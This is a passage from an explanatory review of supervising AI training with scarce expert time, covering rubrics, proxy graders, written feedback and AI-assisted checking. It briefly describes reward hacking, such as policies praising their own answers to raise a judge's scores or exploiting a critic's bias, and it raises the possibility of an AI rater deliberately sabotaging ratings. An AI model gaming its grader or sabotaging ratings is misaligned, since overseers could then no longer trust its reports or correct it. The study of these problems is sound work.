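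Model-written rubrics sometimes beat human-written ones, however. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) compared rubrics for scientific research questions head to head. Rubrics from the paper's automated method won 70% of their matches, plain model-written rubrics won 40%, and human-written rubrics won 28%.

### Training a better model

The best results for model-written rubrics come from studies that trained a model on them. *Compute as Teacher* (Jayalath, Goel and colleagues, 2026) used no human answers or rubrics in training. For each health question, the model being trained writes eight answers. A frozen copy of the original model combines them into one reference answer, then writes at least five yes-or-no criteria that describe it. GPT-4o marks the eight answers against these criteria, and each answer's reward is the share of criteria it meets.

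The researchers trained three small models this way and tested them on 500 HealthBench conversations with physician-written rubrics. For two of the three, training on self-proposed rubrics worked about as well as training on physicians' rubrics, even though the test should, if anything, favour models trained on physicians' rubrics.

A rubric that misses many of an expert's criteria may work this well because, for training, it only has to separate a policy's better attempts from its worse ones. Small models make many obvious mistakes, and obvious criteria may be enough to catch them. As a policy improves, its attempts should differ more in ways that only an expert would notice, so the missing criteria should matter more. The experiments did not test this explanation directly.

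The method is also limited by what the model can already produce. In a test on mathematics problems, where answers can be checked, only about 1% of the questions had a correct combined answer and eight wrong attempts. If none of the policy's discharge summaries mentions that the hospital stopped the aspirin, the reference answer probably won't mention it either, and neither will the rubric.

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *RubricHub*, built a larger automated pipeline and used it to write rubrics for about 110,000 questions. Several models each draft criteria from a sample answer and a set of principles for good rubrics. The pipeline merges the drafts, then compares two strong answers to find harder criteria that separate excellent answers from good ones. Reinforcement learning with these rubrics raised Qwen3-14B-Base from 22.8 to 66.2 on HealthBench. Adding a stage of training on selected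 answers before reinforcement learning raised the score to 69.3, above the 67.2 reported for OpenAI's older GPT-5.

Most of that gain did not depend on the elaborate pipeline, since rubrics that GPT-5.1 wrote in a single step brought the model to 60.9. The starting model also lacked the usual training to follow instructions. Qwen's official version with that training scored 46.7.

Still, the quality of model-written rubrics made a large difference. When Li and colleagues regenerated the rubrics for Gunjal and colleagues' medical questions, the trained model's score rose from 47.7 to 62.1. They did not train a model on expert-written rubrics, so their results don't show whether those would have worked better.

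The training results and *RubricBench* can therefore both be right. Small models can learn a lot from obvious criteria on health questions, while judges still need human criteria to choose between answers when the worse one looks better. Legal memos from a strong model are probably closer to the second case, because most will already meet the obvious criteria.

### A model drafts and an expert reviews

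Developers can use both a model and an expert, an approach Chen and colleagues call human-in-the-loop construction. The model drafts the rubric, and the expert deletes bad criteria, corrects others, adds what is missing and then tests the result on real outputs.

Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026), in *Rubricon*, automated much of the drafting and testing. Their pipeline writes five candidate rubrics for a task and applies them to example answers from a stronger and a weaker model. For each criterion, it subtracts the weaker model's pass rate from the stronger model's. With five drafts from a stronger model and three from a weaker one, the criteria for our physician's patient might come out like this:

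| Criterion | Stronger model | Weaker model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names the new blood thinner and its dose | 5 of 5 | 3 of 3 | 0 |
| Says who will check kidney function, and when | 4 of 5 | 1 of 3 | +0.47 |
| Lists every medicine from the admission record | 2 of 5 | 3 of 3 | −0.60 |

The kidney criterion separates good drafts from bad ones. The weaker model meets the reasonable-sounding criterion about the admission record by copying the old list, including the aspirin the hospital stopped. The pipeline keeps the candidate rubric with the highest average difference and later removes any criterion whose difference is below −0.10.

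Before removing criteria, the pipeline checks the rubric for gaps. It adds useful criteria from the rejected candidates and checks that the rubric covers everything the request states. A model then writes a deliberately bad answer that the rubric might fail to penalise, and a separate reviewer model lists the answer's defects. Another model call turns any defect that the rubric doesn't cover into a new criterion. The pipeline also writes an answer that meets every criterion, and the reviewer lists what a good answer would still need. Finally, the pipeline removes misleading criteria, including those that an evasive answer could satisfy.

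Tkachenko and colleagues measured how closely the resulting rubrics matched expert-written rubrics in ranking answers from eight models. Averaged over four benchmarks, the rank correlation was 0.359 for the initial drafts. Choosing the best draft raised it only to 0.364, while the two searches for defects and omissions raised it from 0.362 to 0.395. Removing bad criteria raised it to 0.408, and repeating the whole process once raised it to 0.428.

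They also trained Qwen3.5-9B on these rubrics. Its HealthBench score rose by a relative 20.5%, finishing 4.5% higher than that of a model trained on rubrics from the strongest competing method. But they did not train a model on the physicians' own rubrics. On Zhang and colleagues' difficult pairs, rubrics from their method chose the better answer only 59.8% of the time, even after they excluded pairs with similar scores. Refining a rubric against real answers seems to help, but it doesn't replace what people contributed on these pairs.

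Tkachenko and colleagues recommend that experts always review and improve the generated rubrics. One reason is that the filter relies on the stronger model being better in every respect that matters. If the stronger model tends to omit something important that the weaker one includes, the filter will remove a correct criterion, so the physician should check the deleted criteria as well as the surviving ones.

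She also needs to test the finished rubric. She could rank eight real summaries without looking at it, then count how many of the 28 pairs the rubric puts in the same order. *GenRubric* (2026) uses this count to compare generated rubrics with expert ones. Her own ranking may be a better standard than rubric scores. *Grading Open-Text Legal Answers, from Law School Exams to Trustworthy Rubric Judges* (2026) describes a study in which practising attorneys graded legal answers written at three levels of quality. When they compared answers directly, they recovered the order of the levels almost perfectly, but their rubric scores barely did.

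A case in the same review is a reason to run this test even when experts wrote the criteria. An AI judge had an examining committee's criteria and the correct legal analysis for a Polish public-procurement exam, yet it scored three AI-written judgments between 85 and 90 out of 100. The committee had scored them between 8 and 37 and failed all three for fundamental errors. Comparing the judge's scores with a few of the committee's is enough to reveal such a gap before training begins.

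### Revising the rubric during training

A rubric that passes this test can still become outdated, because the policy changes during training and starts to do well or badly in new ways. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of policies that learn to praise their own answers. An answer might include "The following advice is the most relevant", and the judge may score it higher as a result. An expert writing the rubric in advance would be unlikely to think of a penalty for this.

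Their method adds criteria during training. For each task, it pairs eight answers from the current policy with eight from an earlier version. Another model, o3-mini, looks for differences between the paired answers that the rubric does not cover and turns them into weighted criteria. After removing duplicates, it adds about eight criteria to the original rubric. The judge then scores the policy's answers with the longer rubric.

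Rezaei and colleagues justify this with a mathematical bound. Suppose the expert's true standard is a weighted sum of criteria, and the rubric contains only some of them with the correct weights. Then:

error in a training step ≤ policy's sensitivity × total weight of the missing criteria

The error is the difference between the step training takes and the step it would take with the complete standard. Sensitivity is how much the probabilities of answers change when the model changes slightly. Adding one heavily weighted missing criterion lowers the limit on the error more than adding several minor ones. This limit holds provided that the judge marks every criterion correctly and the new criteria belong to the expert's standard.

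In experiments with Qwen-2.5-7B, revising rubrics this way improved results by up to 8% over training on fixed, human-written rubrics. The model's additions were therefore useful even when people had already written a rubric.

No expert could approve every new criterion, because a single pass over the 1,864 expert-written training tasks would produce about 15,000 of them. But the developer could pause training occasionally, group similar criteria, and show an expert the most common ones alongside the answers that prompted them. She could approve a penalty for self-praise once for all tasks, and reject a criterion that merely rewards longer answers.

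She could also read a few recent attempts in full. o3-mini is instructed to base new criteria only on the answers, not on its own knowledge, so it will tend to miss anything that both answers omit. The expert can notice such omissions and may think of new criteria herself.

### How to spend the expert's hour

When a model can write the obvious criteria, the expert should start with what the request does not state. The examples in *RubricBench* suggest looking for missing information, impossible demands and cases where the right response is to refuse. Safety tasks, where refusal is often correct, had some of the largest gaps in accuracy between model-written and human-written rubrics. With the same prompting method, Gemini-3-Flash chose the better answer in 25.3% of safety tasks using its own rubrics and in 91.3% using human ones.

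In the blood-thinner case, a model could easily write the criterion about naming the drug and its dose. The physician is more useful for deciding that the family doctor must check kidney function within two weeks, and that continuing the aspirin would be a serious error. She may get better results by wording the aspirin criterion to reward drafts that avoid the error, as Gunjal and colleagues did, than by deducting points for it. Li and colleagues found that training with penalties lowered their model's HealthBench score from 66.2 to 63.2, which they attribute to judges' poor accuracy on negative criteria. She should check the judge's marks either way.

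It may also be worth the expert's time to explain her reasoning before the model drafts anything. On a set of finance and law tasks, Tkachenko and colleagues gave one rubric generator experts' step-by-step reasoning and some example answers. The correlation between rankings from its rubrics and rankings from expert rubrics rose from 0.226 to 0.353, though the example answers may account for part of the increase.

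Experts can instead compare outputs and let a model learn to write rubrics from their choices, but this takes many more judgements. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of research reports, about 17,000 judgements in total. The model trained on these judgements wrote rubrics that picked the preferred report 65.7% of the time, not far below the 71.4% agreement between experts. On Tkachenko and colleagues' four benchmarks, however, its rubrics matched expert rubrics less well than *Rubricon*'s did. An expert with only a few hours would probably do better to write complete rubrics for a varied set of typical cases. A model can then use them as examples when it writes rubrics for similar cases, as in Dhole's method.

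## How far can a few expert judgements be stretched?

Once our physician has written some rubrics, a judge can mark as many drafts as training needs, but its marks drift from hers as the policy changes. Ye and Benton tested a remedy. Training pauses now and then so that the expert can give written feedback on a small batch of new attempts, and the developer uses that feedback to update the proxy before training continues.

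A strong AI model stood in for the expert, which let the researchers see how well a policy does when the expert marks everything. A weaker model served as the policy and as the starting point for the proxy. In one setting, Qwen3-8B, a small open model, wrote 1,000-word stories on 500 topics, and Claude Opus 4.1 marked them. In the other, Claude Haiku 4.5 read about 300 research proposals on AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend, and planned the best first experiment for each. Claude Opus 4.5 marked the plans.

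### Going back to the expert

In the cheaper version of the method, only the proxy's grading instructions change. For the stories, it worked like this:

1. The policy writes new stories, and the expert gives a sample of them a detailed critique and a score from 0 to 100.
2. The expert condenses ten of these assessments into a rubric. The researchers generate 20 rubrics this way and keep the three whose marks agree best with the expert's on a separate set of 800 stories.
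3. The policy trains for 50 steps, with the proxy's average mark as the reward.
4. The expert scores 100 new stories.
5. If the expert's average score has held up, training continues from step 3. If it has clearly fallen, the policy has over-optimised, and the process returns to step 1.

The checks are frequent because Ye and Benton found over-optimisation difficult to reverse. It also began at different points in different runs, so a developer cannot find the point in one run and rely on it in the next.

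The more demanding version fine-tunes the proxy model. The expert assesses a few thousand attempts, and the proxy learns to write the same assessments. Every few hundred steps, the expert assesses attempts from the latest policy, and the proxy trains on those assessments too.

### Comparing proxies before training

Step 2 needs a way to compare proxies without a full training run for each. Ye and Benton used the correlation between the proxy's advantages and the expert's, where an advantage is an attempt's score minus the average for its group. An example with four attempts shows why this should predict progress:

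| | Attempt 1 | Attempt 2 | Attempt 3 | Attempt 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert's score | 80 | 60 | 40 | 20 | 50 |
| Proxy's score | 70 | 75 | 50 | 45 | 60 |
| Expert's advantage | +30 | +10 | −10 | −30 | 0 |
| Proxy's advantage | +10 | +15 | −10 | −15 | 0 |
| Product of the advantages | 300 | 150 | 100 | 450 | 250 |

Suppose the policy is equally likely to produce each attempt. Training uses only the proxy's advantages, and it changes each attempt's probability by roughly step size × current probability × advantage. With a step size of 0.01, the probability of attempt 1 rises from 25% to 27.5% and that of attempt 2 to 28.75%. Attempts 3 and 4 fall to 22.5% and 21.25%. The policy's average score from the expert is now:

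0.275 × 80 + 0.2875 × 60 + 0.225 × 40 + 0.2125 × 20 = 52.5

The average has risen by 2.5 points, although the expert's scores played no part in the training step. The general rule is:

change in the expert's average score ≈ step size × average product of the two advantages

In the example, this is 0.01 × 250 = 2.5. The product is positive when an attempt's expert and proxy scores are both above average or both below, and negative when one is above and the other below. The average expert score therefore rises as long as the positive products outweigh the negative ones.

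The correlation is the average product divided by the spreads (standard deviations) of both sets of advantages. The expert's advantages have a spread of 22.4 and the proxy's 12.7, so the correlation is 250/(22.4 × 12.7), or about 0.88. If training also divides advantages by their spread, as GRPO usually does, one step using the proxy's scores achieves about 88% of what a step using the expert's scores would. The proxy's scores average ten points higher than the expert's, but this does no harm because subtracting the average removes the difference. The proxy's mistake in preferring attempt 2 to attempt 1 lowers the correlation slightly.

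The rule describes only the next small step. Ye and Benton found that it generally overestimated progress and often predicted an improvement while the expert's scores were falling. This may be because quality can collapse suddenly, for example when the stories become incoherent or far too long. The correlation also tends to fall as training goes on.

Two proxies with similar correlations can differ in how long a policy can train against them before it over-optimises. When the researchers gave the proxy five of the expert's assessments as examples instead of a rubric, it could reach a high correlation, but the policy over-optimised sooner. The correlation is therefore most useful for choosing between proxies of the same kind, such as the 20 rubrics in step 2.

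### How much of the possible gain each method recovered

Training directly on the expert's scores raised the stories' scores by 39 points out of 100 and the research plans' scores by 18. Ye and Benton treated these increases as the possible gain and measured what share of it each method recovered.

One baseline trained the policy against the untouched proxy, which had the expert's grading instructions but none of its feedback. This recovered 8% and 39%, which are somewhat generous figures because the researchers used the expert to decide when to stop. Another baseline used the expert's feedback to improve the policy's instructions without changing the policy itself. It recovered nothing for stories and 25% for plans.

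The table compares the untouched proxy with the two ways of updating it. A sample is one attempt that the expert assessed, and the savings are relative to training directly on the expert's scores.

| Update to the proxy | Stories (Qwen3-8B) | Research plans (Haiku 4.5) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 39% |
| New rubrics | up to 35%, with 50 times fewer samples | up to 35%, with 30 times fewer samples |
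| Fine-tuning | about 80% with up to 20 times fewer samples, or 100% with 3 times fewer | 100% with 10 times fewer samples |

Rubrics helped with the stories, but performance barely improved after the first update. Most stories scored nearly full marks under later rubrics, which left little difference between scores for training to use. Ye and Benton think that once a policy has trained against a proxy, it becomes harder to correct the proxy's judgement by changing its instructions.

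For the research plans, rubrics did no better than the unmodified proxy. Haiku was already a much better grader than Qwen, and the researchers suggest that more capable models may benefit less from explicit guidance. If so, rewriting the rubric may not help much when a developer's judge is already strong.

Showing the proxy two assessed stories on the same topic recovered about 35% of the gain from around 5,000 samples, but a separate rubric for each story topic barely helped. In Gunjal and colleagues' experiments, rubrics for individual questions worked better than a general list. The results may differ because a medical question requires particular facts, while a story topic of a few words requires very little.

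Fine-tuning recovered far more, and it recovered the whole gain when it used 20,000 assessed stories at the start and 10,000 more in each round. With 3,000 at the start and 1,500 per round, it recovered about 80% before training became unstable. For the research plans, these smaller numbers were enough to recover the whole gain. The first batch can't be much smaller, though, because fine-tuning Qwen on only a few assessments made it agree with the expert less than before.

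A further experiment shows why the later batches matter. The researchers trained a new policy from scratch against the fine-tuned proxy from each round. All of these proxies matched the expert's judgements about equally well on stories from the untrained policy. But the new policy did not reach the full gain when trained against the first-round proxy, which had learned only from such stories. It did with the proxies from the second and third rounds. If our physician spends all her hours before training starts, the judge will learn only about the mistakes in early drafts.

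### The cost in hours

The rubric method used about 3,000 samples on the stories. At 10 minutes each, they would take a human expert 500 hours, or three months of full-time work. Direct training would take about 16,700 hours, or 33 times as long. The ratio is 33 rather than 50 because Ye and Benton give the number of samples for direct training only to the nearest power of ten, which is 100,000. A 50-fold reduction implies about 150,000.

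Very little of the 500 hours goes into teaching the proxy. The ten assessments behind a rubric take 100 minutes. The 800 assessments for choosing between rubrics take 133 hours, and each check for over-optimisation takes another 17. A physician with 50 hours could do three of these checks and nothing else. The developer would have to check fewer drafts or do so less often, and would then be slower to notice that the summaries were getting worse.

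Fine-tuning requires more hours of work, at least 500 for the first batch and 250 for each later round. On the stories, it used about two and a half times as many samples as the rubrics and recovered more than twice as much of the gain. It is probably the better choice for a developer who can spare the hours for the first batch.

### What to ask the expert for

The advantage of written feedback over scores looks even larger given how much data each grader had. The grader that learned from scores alone had as much data as the largest fine-tuning budget, starting with 20,000 assessed stories, yet policies soon over-optimised against it. Graders that learned from written feedback, with or without scores, started with only 3,000 and recovered about 80% of the possible gain.

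A likely reason is that a score, like a comparison, doesn't show what the expert was reacting to. If a draft gets 40 because it continues the aspirin, a grader that is given only the score might attribute the low score to the draft's length, and the policy could then earn more reward just by writing shorter drafts.

The proxy learns from feedback without scores through a technique called context distillation. It reads a story together with the expert's critique, then writes its own assessment and score. The researchers discard any assessment that mentions the critique and train the proxy to produce the rest from the story alone. The proxy thus learns to identify what the expert pointed out without seeing the critique. Our physician could write "continues the aspirin that we stopped" without giving a score.

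Ye and Benton tested two ways of saving the expert's time for the drafts that are hardest for the proxy to grade, and neither produced a better proxy than choosing stories at random. One method chose stories on which the proxy's repeated marks varied most, and the other chose stories on which its advantages differed most from the expert's. Two sets of grading instructions written from the same stories differed more in quality than the selection methods did on average. An expert writing a rubric will therefore probably gain more from testing several versions than from searching for the perfect examples.

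Other studies have found that selection helps. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) matched standard training on 200,000 comparisons with fewer than 20,000, partly by seeking out informative comparisons. *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (2025) also reports that choosing comparisons adaptively works better than choosing them at random when human effort is limited. These studies concern reward models that learn from many comparisons, whereas Ye and Benton picked a handful of stories from a pool of about 100 to put into the proxy's instructions. Selection may still matter when an expert provides thousands of judgements for fine-tuning.

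### Tests with human feedback

The main weakness of these experiments is that they used a stronger model in place of a human expert. Opus 4.1's scores for the same story varied by 4 to 5 points, but it followed the same instructions every time. A physician may disagree with her colleagues or rely on criteria she cannot put into words. Ye and Benton also ran each method only once or twice on two tasks, so small differences between methods may be due to chance.

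Evidence from people is stronger for one part of the result, the value of written reasons. A judge choosing between two answers will be right half the time by guessing, so a correct choice is weak evidence of sound reasoning. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, found that 20–30% of correct choices came with flawed critiques, even from leading models. In one example, a judge preferred the better answer about the causes of the French Revolution for its structure and called both answers accurate. A human reviewer had preferred the same answer because the other contained historical errors.

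If training rewards only the choice, it reinforces this kind of reasoning too. Wang and colleagues therefore gave judges extra reward for making the same main points as a human critique. These judges did better on a test set of human preferences than judges trained on the choices alone.

A follow-up study, *EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), extended a limited supply of human critiques to a larger dataset. It had 60,000 pairs of answers with the preferred answer marked, but used human critiques for only 12,000 of them. A helper model learned from these critiques to list the points that a good critique of a given pair should cover, then wrote such lists for the other 48,000 pairs as well. During training, the judge earned a reward for choosing the right answer and a bonus for covering the listed points correctly, but no bonus if it chose the wrong answer.

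A judge built on Qwen3-4B averaged 69.2 across seven tests after this training, compared with 65.9 after training on the choices alone. Training the same judge only to imitate the human critiques lowered its score from 62.9 to 61.4. Imitating expert answers had also worked poorly in Gunjal and colleagues' experiments.

The better judges also produced better policies. Training a policy for 100 steps with an *EnGRICH* judge raised its score on Arena-Hard, a test of difficult requests, from 15.2 to 21.4. Training with a judge that had learned from choices alone raised it to 19.2. The *EnGRICH* judge improved as the number of human critiques rose from zero to 3,000, 6,000 and 12,000. But 12,000 critiques would take 2,000 hours at 10 minutes each. Neither study tested professional work such as discharge summaries or legal memos.

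Jeong and colleagues came closer to a test with domain experts, although they trained on simulated edits. Nurse practitioners compared summaries of ten hospital stays written by the trained models and the untrained model. In 80% of cases, they found the untrained model more faithful to the record than a model trained on the raw edits. When the researchers removed the unsupported edits before training, the nurse practitioners found the trained model at least as faithful as the untrained one in 90% of cases. But the researchers did not use these judgements in any later round, so the study does not test whether going back to the experts during training would have helped further.

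### Hints that a model learns to do without

A model can also learn from a critique without a proxy reward, by using the critique to produce a better attempt and then training on that attempt. *Learning from Natural Language Feedback* describes an early method of this kind, which needs a small amount of human feedback during training and none afterwards. *Data-Efficient Alignment of Large Language Models with Human Feedback Through Natural Language* reports fine-tuning an older open model, Falcon-40B-Instruct, on about 1,000 records of written feedback. In *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback*, Abadal Lloret, Dhuliawala and colleagues (2024) trained a model to write in response to feedback. On summarisation, their model matched a standard reinforcement-learning method with a fifth of the samples.

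*Memento No More* (Alakuijala, Gao and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to agents that carry out multi-step tasks. Its agent, built on Llama-3.1-70B, answered questions from databases and did office work such as editing spreadsheets and sending emails. It first learned the instructions for its tools well enough to work without being given them. The researchers then read its failed attempts, described each kind of mistake and wrote a hint to correct it. For example, the agent repeated some institutions when listing those behind a research paper, so they wrote a hint to remove duplicates.

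Another model searched the agent's past attempts for steps with the same mistake. The agent redid each of those steps with the hint in view, and was then trained to act the same way without the hint. This is also context distillation, but the model learns to do the task rather than grade it.

The agent learns more from each corrected step than it could from the step's text alone. Before writing each word, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next word. Training brings the probabilities the agent assigns without the hint close to those it assigns with the hint, so the agent also learns which other words would have been reasonable.

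A few hints could produce many training examples. In the second round of training on the database questions, 15 descriptions of mistakes led the researchers to 99 faulty steps. They sampled several corrections for many of these steps and got 208 examples. To stop the agent from forgetting other skills, they also mixed in complete attempts at other tasks where corrections were scarce.

After 36 corrective hints over two rounds, the agent answered 97.9% of the database questions correctly, compared with 88.4% for the original model with all the instructions in its prompt. On the office tasks, the agent succeeded 90.3% of the time after 24 hints, compared with 81.3% for the original model. Learning the initial instructions had already raised the two rates to 91.8% and 82.8% before any corrective hints. In a separate test on types of database question missing from its training, the agent reached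 86.4%, close to the 87.1% of the older and larger GPT-4o.

Our physician might write "Check whether the hospital stopped any medicine on the admission list", and the developer could show the model this hint whenever it begins a list of medicines. If no draft reflects that the hospital stopped the aspirin, there is no correct draft to reward. The hint may lead the model to produce one, which it can then learn from.

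But the researchers wrote the hints themselves, and they were AI specialists working on tasks with known answers. A program could therefore pick out the failed attempts, and people had to read only some of them. With discharge summaries, the physician would have to find the failures first, which could take much longer than writing the hints.

### Labelling rules

Before language models could use a critique, experts could extend their judgement by writing rules. In data programming, a method from the 2010s, the expert writes these rules as short programs instead of labelling examples one by one. Each program either labels an example or leaves it unlabelled. One rule might mark a discharge summary as faulty if it names a blood thinner without a dose, and another if it gives no date for a follow-up appointment. The rules are crude and sometimes contradict one another, so a statistical model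 estimates how reliable each rule is and combines their outputs into labels. Another model then trains on those labels.

In the simplest case, the statistical model can estimate the rules' reliability without knowing any correct labels. Suppose three rules label every example as good or faulty, make their mistakes independently, and are right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time. The first two rules agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens in 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of cases. The first and third agree in 66% of cases, and the second and third in 62%. A developer who knows these three rates of agreement can work backwards to find how accurate each rule is, provided she can assume that each is better than guessing. But if two rules tend to make the same mistakes, their agreement makes both look more reliable than they are.

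Once an expert has written a rule, it can label any number of summaries without taking more of her time, and she can correct it if it turns out to be wrong. But she can write rules only for things a program can detect, such as a missing dose, and a program can't detect whether a summary gives the next doctor the information that matters.

Language models can now help write such rules from an expert's corrections. *Answering clinicians' questions over trial evidence tables with verifiable, feedback-driven language models* (2026) describes a system that answers questions about clinical trials. When a clinician corrects values in an answer, a model writes a program that reproduces the corrections. If there are at least six distinct values, the system hides 30% of them from the model. It accepts the program only if the program matches at least 90% of the values the model saw and at least 90%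 of the hidden ones. In the experiment, the researchers used reference answers to 299 questions instead of clinicians' corrections, and tested the system on 1,201 other questions. In practice, clinicians may make fewer and less consistent corrections, which would give the system less to learn from and to test its programs on.

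## Can AI help an expert check the work?

The methods described so far assume that the expert's judgements are right. If an expert would approve a bad draft even with plenty of time to check it, they first need help with the checking, which an AI assistant might provide.

AI may help an expert check work because confirming an error is usually easier than finding it. Leike's *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* gives the example of a language model that writes an entire codebase. A person reading the code would miss many of the bugs, but if a second model points to a line and gives an input on which it fails, the person only has to check that line. Similarly, a lawyer who would not notice that a memo omits the decisive precedent can look up the case once a model names it.

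Such an assistant doesn't help her find the errors it misses. Some of its claims may also be too hard for her to check. For example, proving that a bug exists might take a complicated test, and she might then need another assistant to find mistakes in the test. Leike imagines building assistants in levels, each trained on tasks that people can evaluate with help from the level below. He concedes that it is hard to know when people can no longer trust an assistant on a task.

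### Testing the help

To find out whether an assistant improves someone's judgement, a developer needs to know the right answers, which is difficult on tasks that experts misjudge. In 2021, Ajeya Cotra proposed a workaround called sandwiching. Researchers pick a task on which a model is more capable than a group of non-experts but less capable than experts. The non-experts try to get reliable work out of the model, using any method except help from the experts. The experts then mark the result. If it comes close to the experts' standard, the same method might also help experts supervise a model that knows more than they do.

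Medical students could check a model's draft discharge summaries with AI help, while senior physicians who know the cases withhold their verdicts until the end.

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) reports an early, simplified version. People answered multiple-choice questions while chatting with a model that often made mistakes. Some questions came from specialised exams, and others were about a 5,000-word story that participants had only five minutes to consult. Existing answer keys took the place of the experts.

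| | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone (best result) | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| People with the model, votes combined | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People working with the model did better than people or the model alone. Participants learned to ask for individual facts before asking for an overall answer, so that a wrong answer would not influence them. They also learned to ask for quotations they could find in the story.

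But the results come from only four people per task. The researchers excluded a fifth person from each group for outperforming the model without help. They also showed participants the correct answer after every question, so participants could learn which strategies worked. Someone supervising a model on a task with no known answers wouldn't get this feedback. Participants sometimes believed plausible but false claims, and even when their combined vote had the highest possible confidence, it was wrong on 19% of the exam questions.

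The story questions suggest a version that needs no less-skilled group. A developer could give one physician 20 minutes and an AI assistant to check the summary of a three-month hospital stay, and give a colleague several days to check it without the assistant. Comparing their verdicts would show how well the assistant makes up for the shorter time.

Leike prefers a test that doesn't depend on trusted expert verdicts. Researchers plant a flaw in a real answer, for example by deleting the sentence that says the hospital stopped the aspirin. They show each reviewer either the original or the flawed version, with or without AI help, and count how often reviewers find the flaw. The planted flaw has to resemble a natural mistake, since otherwise the AI might detect the tampering instead of the error. In a trial with short summaries, people found more flaws when they could read a model's critiques,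 though Leike describes the effect as still fairly subtle.

### Critics that point out errors

OpenAI used planted flaws to train an assistant as well as to test one. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) describes CriticGPT, a model based on GPT-4 that writes comments on code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written, and described each bug as if they had found it in a review. They also checked that an existing critic missed the bug at least some of the time. They then ranked several critiques of the altered code. OpenAI trained a reward model to predict these rankings, then used reinforcement learning to train the critic to write critiques that the reward model scored highly.

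Because the contractors knew where the bug was, they could easily tell which critiques had caught it. Critics trained only on unaltered code did much worse, probably because contractors disagreed more about which critiques of that code were better.

CriticGPT caught more of the inserted bugs than contractors did, although the contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent around 50 minutes on each review. McAleese and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the contractors' shorter reviews, but also to gaps in their knowledge of particular software libraries. For naturally occurring bugs, contractors preferred the model's critiques to human ones 63% of the time.

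The critic also invented bugs and raised trivial complaints much more often than people did. Longer critiques caught more real bugs but contained more false ones. The researchers controlled this by generating 28 candidate critiques and picking the one with the highest total:

total = reward model's score + length setting × number of passages criticised

Suppose one critique scores 3 and criticises two passages, while another scores 2 and criticises six. With a length setting of 0.1, their totals are 3.2 and 2.6, so the shorter critique ranks higher. Raising the setting to 0.5 changes the totals to 4 and 5, so the longer critique ranks higher.

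The best setting depends partly on whether the extra errors found are worth the expert's time. If a short critique of a discharge summary makes four claims, two of them correct, and our physician takes three minutes to check each, she finds two errors in 12 minutes. If a longer critique makes 12 claims, three of them correct, she finds three errors in 36 minutes. The extra 24 minutes are worthwhile if the third error concerns the aspirin, but not if it is a misspelt ward name. McAleese and colleagues did not know which balance would be best for training.

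Contractors who started from the critic's comments wrote more complete reviews than contractors working alone. Their reviews were about as complete as the critic's own and contained fewer invented problems. They mostly filtered the critic's comments, often deleting some but less often adding their own.

The critic also helped decide which work needed a second look. OpenAI ran it on ChatGPT training data that a contractor had rated "flawless", most of which was not code. When it flagged a problem, a second contractor reviewed the answer with the critique, and in 24% of these cases the critique led to a substantially lower rating. Second contractors who reviewed "flawless" answers without critiques gave similarly low ratings only 6% of the time. The two rates are not directly comparable, because the 24% covers only answers the critic had flagged.

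These experiments used short pieces of code, not changes spread across a large project. They also did not test whether a policy trained on the improved reviews writes better code. A critic that repeatedly makes the same mistake could add a new bias to the training data, and a policy could learn to exploit it.

### Sending only uncertain cases to people

If an AI rater is more accurate than people on average, having people check everything can make the ratings worse. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) argue in *Human-AI Complementarity* for combining human and AI ratings because people and AI raters tend to make different mistakes. An AI rater that is better overall may still be worse on particular cases, and a model that learns to fool it during training may not fool a person. People also have to confirm that a model acts according to human values, and an advanced AI rater might deliberately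 sabotage the ratings.

The researchers, most of them at Google DeepMind, tested this on 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models. High-quality raters had already marked each sentence as accurate or inaccurate. The AI rater split a sentence into claims, searched the web for evidence and gave a verdict. It did this 50 times per sentence, and its confidence was the share of valid runs that agreed with the most common verdict. The AI rater was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 80.6% for a majority vote of human raters.

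When the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, the researchers used the human vote instead. This happened for 280 sentences, on which the AI was right 60.5% of the time and people 71.3%. The improvement follows from a simple formula:

gain = share of cases sent to people × (people's accuracy on them − AI's accuracy on them)

Here, the gain is 280/1,918 × (71.3 − 60.5), or about 1.6 percentage points, which brings overall accuracy to 89.3%. If our physician had 5,000 drafts to mark and read only the same share herself, she would read 730 drafts in 122 hours instead of spending 833 hours on all of them. But the human vote combined an average of 5.5 ratings per sentence, and few developers could get five physicians to read each draft.

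Jain and colleagues note that the method depends on the AI being less confident when it is more likely to be wrong. They also chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences on which they measured the gain, so the gain could be smaller on new sentences.

A later study, *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), found almost no gain from combining people and AI on a wider range of tasks, which covered specialist knowledge, facts, long documents and deception. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, was right 68.9% of the time, and a majority vote of people was right 49.9% of the time. Sending uncertain questions to people raised accuracy only to 69.3%.

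People were right and the model wrong on 8.9% of the questions, so handing exactly those questions to people could have added 8.9 points instead of 0.4. But the model was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right, so its confidence gave little indication of which questions to hand over. Ye and Benton also got disappointing results when they chose stories for the expert by how much the proxy's marks varied.

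A judge's confident mistakes are especially dangerous in training. If the judge always accepts the sentence "follow-up has been arranged", it will never send a draft to the physician because of that sentence, however common it becomes. She should therefore also read a random sample of the drafts that the judge rates with high confidence.

### Showing evidence without a verdict

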